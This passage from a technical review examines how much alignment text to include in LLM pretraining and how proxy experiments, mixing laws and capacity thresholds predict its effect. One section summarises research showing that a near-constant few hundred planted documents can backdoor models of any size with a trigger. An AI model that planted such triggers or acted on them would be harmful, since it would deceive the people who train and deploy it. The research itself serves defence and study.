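Zhou and colleagues kept the model size fixed between short and long runs, whereas most proxies are also smaller than the target. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how the best number of passes changes with model size. When they trained every model on the same number of tokens, larger models did best with fewer passes. When they scaled tokens in proportion to parameters, as developers usually do, the best number rose slightly with size. A proxy with the same tokens per parameter as the target should therefore give a cautious estimate of the target's best number of passes, and a number that doesn't cause overfitting in the proxy is unlikely to cause it in the target.

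In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the best number of passes depended mostly on the kind of text, and was five or six for mathematics and three or four for Wikipedia and medical text. The amount of distinct text made almost no difference, but they only tried corpora equal to 2.5, 5 and 10% of the training tokens. In the German experiments of Sedova and colleagues, the smallest corpus made up between 0.1 and 0.5% of the training tokens, and the best number of passes was about 20. Rare corpora may tolerate more repetition because the model sees more fresh text between passes. But the two groups also used different optimizers and data, so it's hard to be sure that rarity explains the difference.

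Both groups measured loss on held-out text. Nobody seems to have checked whether the number of passes that gives the lowest loss on alignment documents also gives the best behavior.

### When the number of documents matters more than the share

For some effects, the share may be the wrong quantity to vary. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data to make models misbehave whenever a particular trigger appeared. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A few hundred planted documents were enough to cause the misbehavior at every size, although they made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest.

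Doubling or halving the clean text for the two smaller models made little difference. In fine-tuning, too, the number of documents mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data varied a hundredfold. A developer who found the necessary share on the smallest model and applied it to the largest would have overestimated the number of documents needed by a factor of more than 20.

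Experiments on memorization suggest the opposite. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted the same book passages, biographies and test questions into training runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each text. For the same model size and number of copies, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less on nearly every test. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

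These results conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues also found that larger models memorize a text from fewer copies. In the main comparison by Souly and colleagues, model size and clean text grew together, so the larger models' faster learning may have offset the dilution. That can't explain the runs in which only the amount of clean text changed. But an inserted biography competes with a lot of similar text, unlike a trigger that appears nowhere else in the data.

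An alignment corpus is closer to the biography in this respect. It is supposed to change how a model behaves across many situations, and the web already contains a lot of text about AI, as Tice and colleagues found with their blocklist. A run ten times longer includes ten times as much of that text, and a fixed number of alignment documents has to counter all of it. The ratio of alignment documents to other documents about AI might be more useful. It stays constant when the alignment share does, as long as the makeup of the web text doesn't change.

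A broad disposition probably also takes more examples to teach. Planted documents all teach the same response to the same cue, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior requires more data. Their few hundred documents contained less than half a million tokens, whereas the charter documents of Baines and colleagues had no clear effect below 19 million tokens. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is in the expected direction. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the planted behavior survives realistic post-training, as the effects of an alignment corpus must if it is to be useful.

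Varying the wording of documents may help. Wei and colleagues trained some models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. At high repetition, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at recalling personal details from a name alone. This result is about facts, but it suggests that 200 documents repeated ten times and 2,000 different documents can have different effects even when the token count is the same.

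A small experiment comparing three models of the same size can show whether count or share matters more for a particular corpus. The first model trains on some number of alignment documents, each seen once. The other two train for four times as long, one on the same documents and one on four times as many. The long run with the original documents should match the short run if the effect depends on the count, while the long run with four times as many should match it if the effect depends on the share. Each run length also needs its own run without alignment documents, because longer training can change the behavior by itself.

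### Which quantity to hold fixed

The choice depends on the decision that the sweep is supposed to inform.

| Question | Hold fixed | Vary | What changes as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How large a share should a plentiful source get? | Run length, with no repetition | Share | Token count and distinct documents |
| How often should the model read an existing corpus? | Distinct documents, run length and tokens per parameter | Passes | Share and token count |
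| Is it better to write more documents or repeat the old ones? | Share and run length | Distinct documents | Passes |
| Will the same documents still work in a longer run? | Distinct documents, passes and model size | Run length | Share |

Whether writing new documents is better than repeating existing ones probably depends on the corpus. When Li and colleagues held the share fixed, four passes over a mathematics corpus were almost as good as one pass over a corpus four times the size. For Wikipedia, more than two passes were clearly worse than fresh text.

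When applying a proxy result to the target, developers should by default keep the corpus's share the same for a broad disposition, because the competing text grows with the run. For a specific fact or a response to a rare cue, keeping the document count the same is the better starting point. If the target will repeat the corpus and the proxy can't do so with enough distinct documents, the developer can at least measure how much repetition matters at the proxy's scale. In the example, the developer would train one proxy on 2,000 documents once and another on 200 of them ten times, preferably with several different draws of 200. If the results differ by more than seed noise, a sweep with fresh documents can't be relied on to predict a run with ten passes.

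## Choosing a formula: what each law predicts as a share approaches zero

Formulas that nearly agree at shares of 10% and above can differ almost a hundredfold in the benefit they predict at 0.1%. The two properties of a law that matter most are its value at a share of zero, which is its prediction for the zero-dose run, and its slope there, which determines how much it predicts the first documents will help.

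Raising one share lowers others, so the slope also depends on which text the small corpus replaces. Below, the small corpus has share *h*, the other sources shrink in proportion, and model size and run length stay fixed. "Loss" means held-out loss on the small corpus, and "gain" means how far that loss falls below its value in a run without the corpus. The same letter can stand for different constants in different laws.

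### Exponentials, straight lines and steps

The exponential law of Ye and colleagues is

loss = *c* + *k* × e^(*t*₁*h*₁ + *t*₂*h*₂ + …)

with one coefficient *t* for each source. As the small corpus replaces other text, the exponent changes in a straight line, so the law simplifies to

loss = *c* + *K* × e^(−*sh*)

*K* is the gap between the loss at a share of zero and the floor *c*, and *s* measures how much more the corpus helps than the text it replaces. At a share of zero, the loss is *c* + *K* and the slope is −*sK*, both finite. A small share *h* lowers the loss by about *sKh*, so within this range ten times as many tokens bring almost ten times the gain.

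Linear regression is simpler still:

loss = *w*₀ + *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + …

A linear law predicts a finite loss at a share of zero and the same slope at every share. A developer who fits the line at shares of 10 to 50% therefore assumes that the thousandth document helps as much as the millionth.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, train small proxies on random mixtures and fit a regression to the results. Their overview of the method calls for a linear regression, but they test both ridge regression, which is linear with a penalty on large weights, and LightGBM, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees. They fitted both to 512 proxies with 1 million parameters, then predicted how 64 models with 1 billion parameters would rank. The rank correlation was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for ridge regression.

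In comparisons of mixing laws, "RegMix" usually means boosted trees, although later papers describe it in different ways. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which compares several mixing methods, identifies the trees as RegMix's main approach. Dai and Zheng list RegMix as a linear formula in a table but fit it with LightGBM, a boosted-tree library, in their experiments.

A decision tree sorts mixtures with questions such as whether the share of code exceeds 12%, and gives the same prediction to all mixtures with the same answers. For any one source there is a lowest split, and below it the prediction doesn't depend on that source's share. The loss at zero is finite, the slope is zero, and the predicted gain from any share below the lowest split is exactly nothing. (Adding the corpus might push some other source across one of its own splits, but the resulting jump would have nothing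 to do with the corpus.)

In a sweep whose smallest non-zero share is 10%, a tree's lowest split must fall between 0 and 10%, but the runs can't determine where. Trees are therefore a poor choice for deciding between 0.1% and 1% of a small corpus, though they can still be the best choice for ranking mixtures of large sources, as they were for Liu and colleagues.

### Power laws and the problem at zero

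Ge, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *BIMIX*, proposed a law in which the loss on a source depends only on that source's share and the number of training steps *s*:

loss = (*A*/*h*^*α*) × (*B*/*s*^*β* + *C*)

For a fixed run length, this is a constant divided by *h*^*α*. As the share approaches zero, the predicted loss rises to infinity and the curve becomes infinitely steep.

Ye and colleagues rejected power laws because "the function value blows up" as the share approaches zero. A model that has never trained on a source can still predict its text fairly well from what it learned elsewhere, and Ye and colleagues point out that observed losses stay below about 10 nats. Even a uniform guess over the 50,277-token vocabulary that Ge and colleagues used would give a loss of only 10.8 nats.

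The predicted loss rises slowly as the share shrinks, however. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, cutting the share from 10% to 0.1% raises the predicted loss by only 26%. Ge and colleagues also had better data at small shares than most. They fitted the law to six mixtures of the Pile, a public training set with 22 sources, and one mixture kept the original proportions. The smallest source, a collection of Enron emails, makes up about 0.14% of the Pile by size. When they plotted loss against share on logarithmic axes, the points fell close to straight lines, as they would under a power law.

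BiMix may be usable for comparing a corpus share of 0.1% with one of 1%. It can't help a developer decide whether to include the corpus at all, because it predicts infinite loss at a share of zero, and therefore an infinite gain from any non-zero share.

The objection rules out a pure power law, but some modified versions stay finite. Ye and colleagues didn't test any of them. All four formulas in their three-source comparison use exponentials, so their law's behavior near zero follows from that initial choice. Their pilot covered shares of 25 to 75%, so it couldn't have tested this behavior.

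Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, keep the power but add up the contributions of all the sources before dividing. For a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, their additive law is

loss = *E* + 1/(*C*₁*h*₁^*γ*₁ + *C*₂*h*₂^*γ*₂ + …) + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

At small shares of one corpus, the contribution of the other sources is nearly constant. With *S* for that contribution and *F* for the terms that don't depend on the mixture, the law becomes

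loss = *F* + 1/(*S* + *Ch*^*γ*)

At a share of zero, the predicted loss is *F* + 1/*S*, which is finite as long as some other source helps the model predict the corpus. If no other source helps, *S* is zero and the law is a pure power law again, so the predicted loss at a share of zero is infinite.

Near zero the gain is roughly *Ch*^*γ*/*S*², so its slope is infinite when *γ* is below 1, finite but nonzero when *γ* is 1, and zero when *γ* is above 1. When the slope is infinite, the gain is still finite, but the first documents have the largest effect per document. If *γ* is 0.5, a share of 0.1% gives roughly a third of the gain from 1%, compared with about a tenth under the exponential law. A developer who trusts the exponential law would be much more willing to pay for ten times as many documents.

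Shukor and colleagues also propose a joint law, in which the effects of model size and run length depend on the mixture too. The extra terms have finite slopes at a share of zero as long as other sources contribute to them, so they don't change whether the law's total slope there is finite.

The additive law predicts well across scales. Shukor and colleagues fitted it to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used it to predict the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion. The average error was below 1% for books and for two web sources, and about 2% for scientific papers. But they kept every source's share at 10% or more, so they estimated *γ* only from shares in that range. Their runs could not test the infinite slope that the formula gives at zero.

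### The offset in the D-CPT law

Que and colleagues avoid infinite loss by adding a small constant *ε*, the offset, to the share:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *Bh*^*η*/*D*^*β* + *C*/(*h* + *ε*)^*γ*

At a share of zero, the loss is *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *C*/*ε*^*γ*. The slope there is −*γC*/*ε*^(*γ*+1), because Que and colleagues require *η* to be greater than 1, which makes the term containing *η* flat at zero. The loss and slope are both finite, but both depend heavily on the offset *ε*.

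The offset *ε* determines roughly where the curve bends. When the share *h* is far above *ε*, *h* + *ε* is almost the same as *h*, and the law behaves like an ordinary power law. When *h* is far below *ε*, *h* + *ε* hardly changes, so the curve is almost straight. Que and colleagues report that the fitted offset is typically near 0.1, or a share of 10%.

With an offset of 0.1 and *γ* between 0.1 and 1, the slope falls by only 10 to 17% as the share rises from 0 to 1%. With an offset of 0.001 and *γ* of 0.1, it would fall by 93% over the same range. A law with an offset of 0.1 is therefore close to a straight line below 1%. Like the exponential, it predicts that a share of 0.1% produces about a tenth of the gain from 1%.

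The data probably don't support such a large offset. The main grid has no shares between 0 and 10%, so a large offset with a high exponent and a small offset with a low exponent can fit almost equally well.

The fitting procedure also adds some uncertainty. Que and colleagues start the search for the offset from 0 and from 0.5, and warn that different starting values for the constants can lead to very different results.

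They also found that the law fails near zero. In an appendix, they add runs with a general-text share of 5% and plot the loss on general text while a model trains mostly on legal text. At shares of 0 and 5%, the loss rose as training went on. The law predicts that the loss falls with more training at any share above zero and stays constant at zero. In all six fields, the change from rising to falling loss came at some share between 0 and 10%.

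Que and colleagues set these cases aside, partly because practitioners may not care about very small shares. The model had probably learned general text earlier and was now forgetting it. The finding therefore applies most directly to a developer who adds a little alignment data to later training so that the model retains what it learned before. It might not hold for a corpus that is new to the model.

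The table compares the laws' predictions near zero. The last column shows how many times larger the gain is at a share of 1% than at 0.1%.

| Law | Loss at zero | Slope at zero | Gain at 1% relative to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Finite | Finite | Just under 10 times |
| Linear regression | Finite | Same as everywhere else | 10 times |
| Boosted trees | Finite | Zero | No gain at either, if both are below the lowest split |
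| BiMix | Infinite | Infinite | Undefined |
| Additive | Finite if other sources help | Infinite if *γ* is below 1 | About 3 times if *γ* is 0.5 |
| D-CPT, offset of 0.1 | Finite | Finite | 9 to 9.5 times |

### A worked illustration

An invented curve shows how large the differences can be. Suppose the true loss on a small corpus is

loss = 2 + 0.5 × (*h* + 0.001)^(−0.1)

This is a power law with a floor of 2 nats and an offset of 0.001. At a share of zero, the loss is 2.998 nats. A share of 0.1% lowers it by 0.067 nats to 2.931, and a share of 1% lowers it by 0.213 nats to 2.785. No experiment has shown that a real alignment corpus follows this curve, and the numbers below are only illustrations.

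A developer runs a sweep at shares of 10, 30 and 50% and fits an exponential to the losses. The fit passes through all three points exactly and stays within about 0.003 nats of the true curve between 10 and 50%. But it predicts a gain of only 0.007 nats from adding 1%, which is 30 times too small, and 0.0007 nats from adding 0.1%, which is about 90 times too small. At a share of zero, it predicts a loss of 2.689, which is 0.31 nats too low.

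A zero-dose run would expose that error. Including the run in the fit helps but doesn't solve the problem, as the table shows. Each formula in the table passes exactly through the listed points, except the straight line, which is a least-squares fit.

| Fitted formula | Shares in the sweep | Predicted gain at 1% | Predicted gain at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True curve | – | 0.213 | 0.067 |
| Straight line | 10, 30, 50% | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
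| Exponential | 10, 30, 50% | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| Exponential | 0, 10, 50% | 0.068 | 0.007 |
| Power law with an offset of 0.1 | 0, 10, 50% | 0.089 | 0.010 |
| Additive law | 0, 10, 30, 50% | 0.230 | 0.123 |

With the zero-dose run included, the exponential's prediction is still too low by a factor of three at 1% and nine at 0.1%. The power law with an offset of 0.1 does only slightly better. It has the same form as the true curve, but the wrong offset alone makes its prediction at 0.1% almost seven times too small. Ordinary noise in a sweep could easily hide this error, because the power law matches the true curve exactly at zero and to within 0.02 nats between 10% and 50%.

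The additive law's prediction is the closest at a 1% share, but at 0.1% it is nearly twice the true gain. The law's fitted exponent is about 0.37, so its curve becomes infinitely steep as the share approaches zero, while the true curve levels off at shares below its offset.

A pure power law also predicts too high a loss at tiny shares. Even if the developer knows that the floor is 2 nats and fits the other parameters at shares of 1% and 10%, the law predicts a loss of 2.980 at 0.1%, compared with a true loss of 2.931. This error is modest, but it grows as the share falls. Below about 0.08%, the predicted loss is higher than the true zero-dose loss, as if adding a few documents were worse than adding none.

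The true curve in this example falls steeply at first, which favors the additive law. If the true curve were exponential, the sweep at 10, 30 and 50% would give nearly the same results, and the exponential law would stay accurate as the share approaches zero.

### What a high R-squared measures

Published tests of mixing laws usually report R-squared, the fraction of the variation in loss that the formula explains. Chen and colleagues fitted the exponential law to six combinations of sources, using models with 160 million parameters, and got an average R-squared of 0.991. This is strong evidence that the law describes ordinary mixtures well, but we can infer little from it about small shares, mainly because of the shares they tested.

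The mixtures of two sources used shares from 10 to 90% in steps of ten points. The 10 mixtures of three sources and 40 mixtures of seven sources were drawn at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Only about 2% of the shares in these random draws should fall below 1%, too few to have much influence on the score.

R-squared also compares the errors with the total variation in the sweep, most of which comes from large changes in share. The mean squared error in these fits was 0.00089, so a typical error was about 0.03 nats, almost half the true gain from a share of 0.1% in the illustration.

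The invented curve shows more clearly that a formula can fit well at large shares and still be far off at small ones. A least-squares exponential fitted to the curve at shares of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% has an R-squared of about 0.996, slightly better than the average that Chen and colleagues report. But at the 1% share that the developer cares about, it predicts a gain of 0.006 nats, while the true gain is 0.213 nats, more than thirty times as large.

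Chen and colleagues also found a pair of sources that the exponential law fits badly. When they mixed books with C4, a set of web pages, the loss on books fell as the share of books rose, but beyond a certain point it began to rise. A model apparently predicts books better if it also trains on some web text. The exponential law can't fall and then rise, and its R-squared dropped to 0.558.

They note that the bend lies at the edge of the simplex, where losses are high and the best mixture is unlikely to be. The law still chose 18% books, close to the 20% that a direct search found, which is reassuring for large sources. But a mixture that is only 0.1% alignment data is always at that edge, so a developer with a small corpus can't assume errors there are harmless.

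### A theory of competing skills

All of these laws describe curves observed at larger shares. Dai and Zheng instead start from a theory of what a model learns, so we can work out what happens at a tiny share without extrapolating a curve.

They treat each source as a collection of skills, a few common and many rare, whose frequencies follow a power law. All sources share the most common skills, such as basic grammar, but each rarer skill belongs to only one source. A model has the capacity for a limited number of skills, and training selects the ones that reduce the training loss most. Sources therefore compete for capacity, and increasing a source's share means that learning its skills reduces the loss more.

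To put this in symbols, rank the skills of source *i* from most to least common, and let *x* be the rank at which the model stops learning them. The loss from everything beyond that rank is *cx*^(−*b*), where *b* depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. The value of learning the next skill is

*h* × *bc* × *x*^(−(*b*+1))

Training adds skills to each source's list until the next skill has the same value, *λ*, in every source. The sources share the first *H* skills, which Dai and Zheng assume the model always learns.

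The behavior at a tiny share follows from these assumptions. The first skill that belongs only to the small corpus comes just after rank *H*, and its value is *h* × *bc* × *H*^(−(*b*+1)). If that is less than *λ*, the model's capacity is better spent elsewhere, and it learns none of the corpus's own skills. The loss on the corpus then stays flat until the share reaches

*h*\* = *λH*^(*b*+1)/(*bc*)

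Because the corpus is small, the large sources determine *λ* almost entirely. Above *h*\*, the part of the loss that comes from the corpus's own skills is proportional to *h*^(−*b*/(*b*+1)). If *b* is 0.5, this part falls by about half as the share rises from *h*\* to ten times *h*\*.

The theory doesn't determine whether *h*\* is large or small in practice. For example, suppose a corpus and a large source have the same *c* and the same *b* of 0.5, and the large source has a 50% share. If the model learns the large source's skills down to a rank of 100 times *H*, *h*\* is 0.05%, but if it learns them only down to 10 times *H*, *h*\* is 1.6%. A model with more capacity learns skills further down the ranking, so *h*\* should be lower for the target than for a small proxy. The next section covers experiments on such thresholds.

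Exponentials and offset power laws can't produce this shape, because they are always steepest at zero. Dai and Zheng also give an approximate formula for *x* that is easier to compute, but it assumes that *x* is much larger than *H*. It shouldn't be used for tiny shares, because it removes the flat stretch and the predicted loss goes to infinity.

Real sources overlap more than the theory allows, and this probably matters for an alignment corpus. Web text already covers many of the same ideas about AI. Some of these may appear on the web almost often enough to be worth learning, and a few extra documents could push them past that threshold. With many skills at different distances from the threshold, each small increase in the corpus's share would push a few more past it, and the loss would fall gradually from the start. Dai and Zheng tested their theory on synthetic data with overlapping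 rare skills, and the overall error stayed low with up to 40% overlap, but the test wasn't designed to check the shape of the curve near zero.

Their full law adds a term for noise, because a model learns a skill less precisely when it sees fewer examples:

loss = *cx*^(−*b*) + *A*/(*Dh*)^*a* + *E*

*Dh* is the number of training tokens from the source. The noise term goes to infinity as the share approaches zero, so the full law has the same problem as BiMix and loses the flat stretch that the capacity argument produces. This looks like a side effect of the approximation, because the noise is supposed to come from skills that the model has room for, and below *h*\* it has no room for skills that belong only to the corpus.

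### How well the theory fits

Dai and Zheng compared their laws with the older ones on 64 models from Liu and colleagues, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on a random mixture of 17 sources from the Pile. They fitted each law to some of the models and used it to predict the losses of the rest.

| Law | Fitted constants | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
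| Full theory | 85 | 1.5% | 0.034 |
| Theory without noise | 51 | 2.1% | 0.051 |
| Additive | 595 | 2.2% | 0.052 |
| BiMix | 34 | 3.0% | 0.144 |
| Boosted trees | – | 6.5% | 0.136 |
| Exponential | 323 | 7.0% | 0.059 |

The full theory has the lowest error and uses about a seventh as many constants as the additive law. It also transfers across scales. When fitted only to models with 122 million parameters, it produced a mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model that did as well as one from an additive law fitted at larger scales, including 1 billion parameters.

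The exponential's weak result is harder to interpret, since Chen and colleagues found that it fit so well. The exponential needs 19 constants per source here, which is a lot to estimate from fewer than 64 models. Its absolute error is also close to the additive law's. A relative error of 7% is compatible with an absolute error of 0.059 nats only if some losses are below 1 nat, so the exponential must do worst on sources that are very easy to predict. The small number of models also puts the trees at a disadvantage, because Liu and colleagues trained theirs on 512 runs.

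None of these scores measures accuracy at shares near zero, because they average over 17 sources and all the test mixtures. For laws that divide by a power of the share, including the full theory, Dai and Zheng dropped every observation in which the source's share was zero, so the best score includes no such runs. Dai and Zheng also don't list *H* among the constants they fit, so the position of any flat stretch depends partly on a value set in advance.

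### A formula for one small corpus

For a single small corpus, the most flexible of these formulas is the short form of the additive law, *F* + 1/(*S* + *Ch*^*γ*). As the corpus's share rises from zero, the curve can start steeply (*γ* < 1), in a straight line (*γ* = 1) or slowly (*γ* > 1). A power law with a freely fitted offset can start steeply or almost straight, but not slowly. The additive law's short form has the same shape as the Hill equation, which pharmacologists fit to the effects of drugs at different doses.

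Both formulas have four constants, so a developer needs runs at four different shares, including zero, to determine them, and runs at more shares to check the fit. If the formulas predict different results at the planned share, the runs haven't determined the shape of the curve, even if both formulas fit them well.

The formula matters much less when some of the runs are close to the planned share. In the illustration, an exponential fitted to runs at 0, 0.1 and 1% predicts a gain of 0.145 nats at a share of 0.3%, where the true gain is 0.129. The same formula fitted to runs at 10, 30 and 50% predicts 0.002.

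## When a small share has no effect until it crosses a threshold

The flat stretch that the theory of competing skills predicts also appears in real training runs. Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into web text and found that a model learned almost nothing from them until their share passed a critical value, then learned them quickly. No formula can locate such a threshold if every run in the sweep is on the same side of it.

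### Biographies mixed with web text

Each biography gives an invented person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in five short sentences. The wording and order of the sentences change each time the model sees the biography, so the model has to learn the facts rather than a fixed string of words. To test recall, Gu and colleagues gave the model the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked whether it completed it correctly. Guessing would succeed 0.44% of the time, averaged over the five attributes.

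They trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens, of which 10 to 45% came from a set of 320,000 biographies. The table gives the average recall over three seeds.

| Share of biographies | Recall | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 15 and 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

At shares up to 20%, the models did no better than guessing. A 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at a 30% share and about 80% accuracy at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters showed similar jumps in shorter runs with fewer biographies. The jump also appears in held-out loss, so it doesn't come from scoring answers as right or wrong, and mixing laws that predict loss must account for it too.

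Longer training did not make up for a share that was too low, at least in this setting. To test whether the low-share runs were too short, Gu and colleagues kept the share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer and the 410-million-parameter model four times longer. Recall stayed near zero in both, even though the smaller model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times. At a 45% share, the smaller model had recalled most of the facts after roughly 450 passes.

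### How limited capacity produces a threshold

The models did have room for the biographies. Each person's five attributes contain about 46 bits, so the biographies of 320,000 people contain about 15 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite an estimate that language models can store about two bits per parameter, or 140 million bits for the 70-million-parameter model. The biographies would fill about a tenth of that.

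But web text competes for the same space, and Gu and colleagues assume that a fully trained model divides its space to minimize total loss. The threshold follows from comparing how much one more bit of storage would lower that loss if used for each source.

Suppose a model can store *M* bits, and the biographies have share *h*. Each fact comes up with probability *p* at a random position in the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the loss on the biographies by *p*, measured in bits. Since the biographies are only a fraction *h* of training, total loss falls by

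*h* × *p*

For web text, Gu and colleagues assume the usual power law, in which loss is a constant plus *A*/*M*^*α*. One more bit then lowers the web loss by *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1), and lowers total loss by

(1 − *h*) × *αA*/*M*^(*α*+1)

As long as the second quantity is larger, even the last bit of the model's capacity is better spent on web text, and the model stores none of the biographies. At a small share, 1 − *h* is close to 1, so the threshold share is approximately

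*h*\* = *αA*/(*pM*^(*α*+1))

Training length doesn't appear in this formula, which is why longer training doesn't help a fully trained model below the threshold.

Dai and Zheng make much the same argument about skills that differ widely in frequency. As the share rises, these skills become worth learning one after another, so loss falls gradually. The facts in the biographies are all equally common, so they become worth learning at almost the same share.

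The biographies don't all cross the threshold at exactly the same share, because each one the model stores leaves less capacity for web text and makes the remaining capacity more valuable. If the biographies need a tenth of the capacity, the formula implies that the model should go from learning none to learning all of them as their share rises from, for example, 28% to 31%. The measured rise is much slower, with recall only 58% at a share of 45%, probably because real training is far from the ideal learner in the theory.

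### Raising the frequency of each fact

The threshold falls as *p* rises, so a developer who can't increase the share can try to make each fact more frequent within the corpus. Gu and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first is to discard part of the corpus so that each remaining fact appears more often.

They trained 410-million-parameter models on random subsets of the 1.28 million biographies, keeping the share at 20%. They scored each model on everyone in the full set, including people missing from its subset. The table converts these scores to approximate recall for the biographies in each subset, and adds two runs on the full set at higher shares.

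| Biographies in training | Share | Share per million biographies | Recall for those biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 30% | 23% | Near zero |
| 800,000 | 20% | 25% | 2% |
| 720,000 | 20% | 28% | 70% |
| 640,000 | 20% | 31% | 74% |
| 1.28 million | 40% | 31% | 80% |
| 320,000 | 20% | 63% | 93% |

The third column predicts recall far better than the share does. Two runs gave each biography the same frequency, one with 640,000 biographies at a 20% share and the other with twice as many at 40%. Their recall was similar even though their learning-rate schedules differed. Increasing the corpus by 11%, from 720,000 to 800,000 biographies, eliminated almost all of what the model learned.

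Subsampling also reduced the model's general ability less than raising the share did. At a 30% share, average accuracy on five standard benchmarks fell by 2.1 percentage points compared with a model trained only on web text, and recall remained near zero. With half the biographies at a 20% share, accuracy fell by 1.0 point.

The second remedy is to restate facts in a shorter form, so that each takes fewer tokens and comes up more often. Gu and colleagues tested this on a corpus of real text, made up of the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles about 275,000 people and ten paraphrases of each. They continued training an existing 410-million-parameter model with this corpus at a 10% share, and added one-line entries giving only a name, birth date and occupation without changing the total share.

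Near a threshold, a modest change in frequency can have a very large effect. When the short entries had a tenth as many tokens as the original corpus, each fact was about twice as frequent and the model learned four times as many birth dates. With three-tenths as many tokens, each fact was about three times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many dates. Subsampling half of this corpus also gave a fourfold gain.

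### A small proxy can show nothing

In the formula, the threshold also falls as capacity grows, in proportion to 1/*M*^(*α*+1). Gu and colleagues tested this at a share much closer to that of an alignment corpus, mixing 10,000 biographies into web text at 1%. They divided the biographies into 100 groups with very different frequencies and found the most common group that the model recalled less than 80% of the time. That group's frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, fairly close to the exponent of 1.28 they expected from the web loss.

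With an exponent of 1.15, a model 100 times larger has a threshold about 200 times lower. If a 7-billion-parameter target starts to learn a corpus at a share of 0.01%, a 70-million-parameter proxy would need about 2%. A developer who ran the proxy at 0.1, 0.3 and 1% would see no difference from the zero-dose run, and might drop a corpus that the target would learn at any of those shares.

The factor of 200 is only a rough guide. In the main experiments, the share needed per biography fell by a factor of three or four between 70 million and 410 million parameters, but an exponent of 1.15 predicts a factor of almost eight. That slower decline, extrapolated to a model 100 times larger, gives a factor of about 30. The two kinds of experiment define the threshold differently, and 32 billion tokens may have been too few for the larger model to reach its limit.

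*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) also supports the general pattern. The researchers trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus a new task, such as comparing tokens according to a hidden order. They included anywhere from roughly a thousand examples of the task per batch to one every ten batches, and only the larger models learned the task when it was rare.

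Huang and colleagues also found a process that could keep a small model below the threshold however long it trains. Each batch containing the rare task moves the model slightly toward a solution, but updates from common text undo that progress before the next one. A larger model retains more of the progress. When the researchers grouped the same number of examples into less frequent batches, the model learned the task less well, so the spacing of the examples matters as well as their overall frequency.

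Evidence from finished models is consistent with this. In three families of open models, Gu and colleagues found that larger models could answer questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects, again roughly following a power law. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that larger models correctly recall less-cited papers. Neither result establishes that training frequency is the cause, and *Predictable Confabulations* cautions that only controlled pretraining could do so.

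### Fitting a smooth curve across a jump

Smooth formulas fail in opposite directions on the two sides of a threshold. An invented example shows both failures. Suppose the loss on a small corpus is 3 nats at any share up to 0.5%, and above that is

loss = 2 + (0.005/*h*)^(1/3)

At a share of 1%, the loss is 2.79 nats, which is 0.21 lower than at 0%. A developer who trains at 0, 1 and 5% can fit an exponential exactly through all three losses. The fitted curve predicts a gain of 0.07 nats at 0.3% and 0.02 at 0.1%, although neither share has any effect. The predictions are wrong because an exponential has to fall smoothly between 0 and 1%.

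Another developer trains only at shares of 0, 0.1 and 0.3%. The loss is 3 nats at all three, so every formula that fits these losses well is flat and predicts no gain at 1%. More runs at those shares would make the developer more confident in this wrong prediction.

Gu and colleagues found the first kind of error in real data when they measured how many training steps the 70-million-parameter model needed to reach 40% recall. They fitted a power law and an exponential curve to runs at shares of 30% and above. Both curves fitted those runs closely, with R-squared values of 0.985 and 0.998, but at 25% the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the power law predicted and more than twice as many as the exponential predicted.

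### Whether alignment documents behave like biographies

The 30% threshold comes from biographies of 320,000 unrelated people, where the text about any one person is about one token in a million at that share. It would make a corpus at 1% useless, but it may not apply to an alignment corpus, which covers far fewer separate things. Tice and colleagues generated multiple documents for each of the test questions they targeted, and the constitution that Minder and colleagues used has 35 principles. If a corpus at a 0.1% share covered 35 principles equally, each would get about one token in 35,000, or 30 times as much text as a biography at the threshold.

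By this reasoning, an alignment corpus should cross its threshold at a much lower share than the biographies did. One result from Gu and colleagues supports this. They added examples of a single simple task, finding the largest of 30 numbers, to a mathematics corpus and mixed that corpus with web text. When the mathematics corpus made up half of the mixture, the examples were only about 0.01% of all training tokens, yet a 70-million-parameter model solved 60% of new problems. Every example used the same procedure, so the model saw that procedure many times despite the examples' small share.

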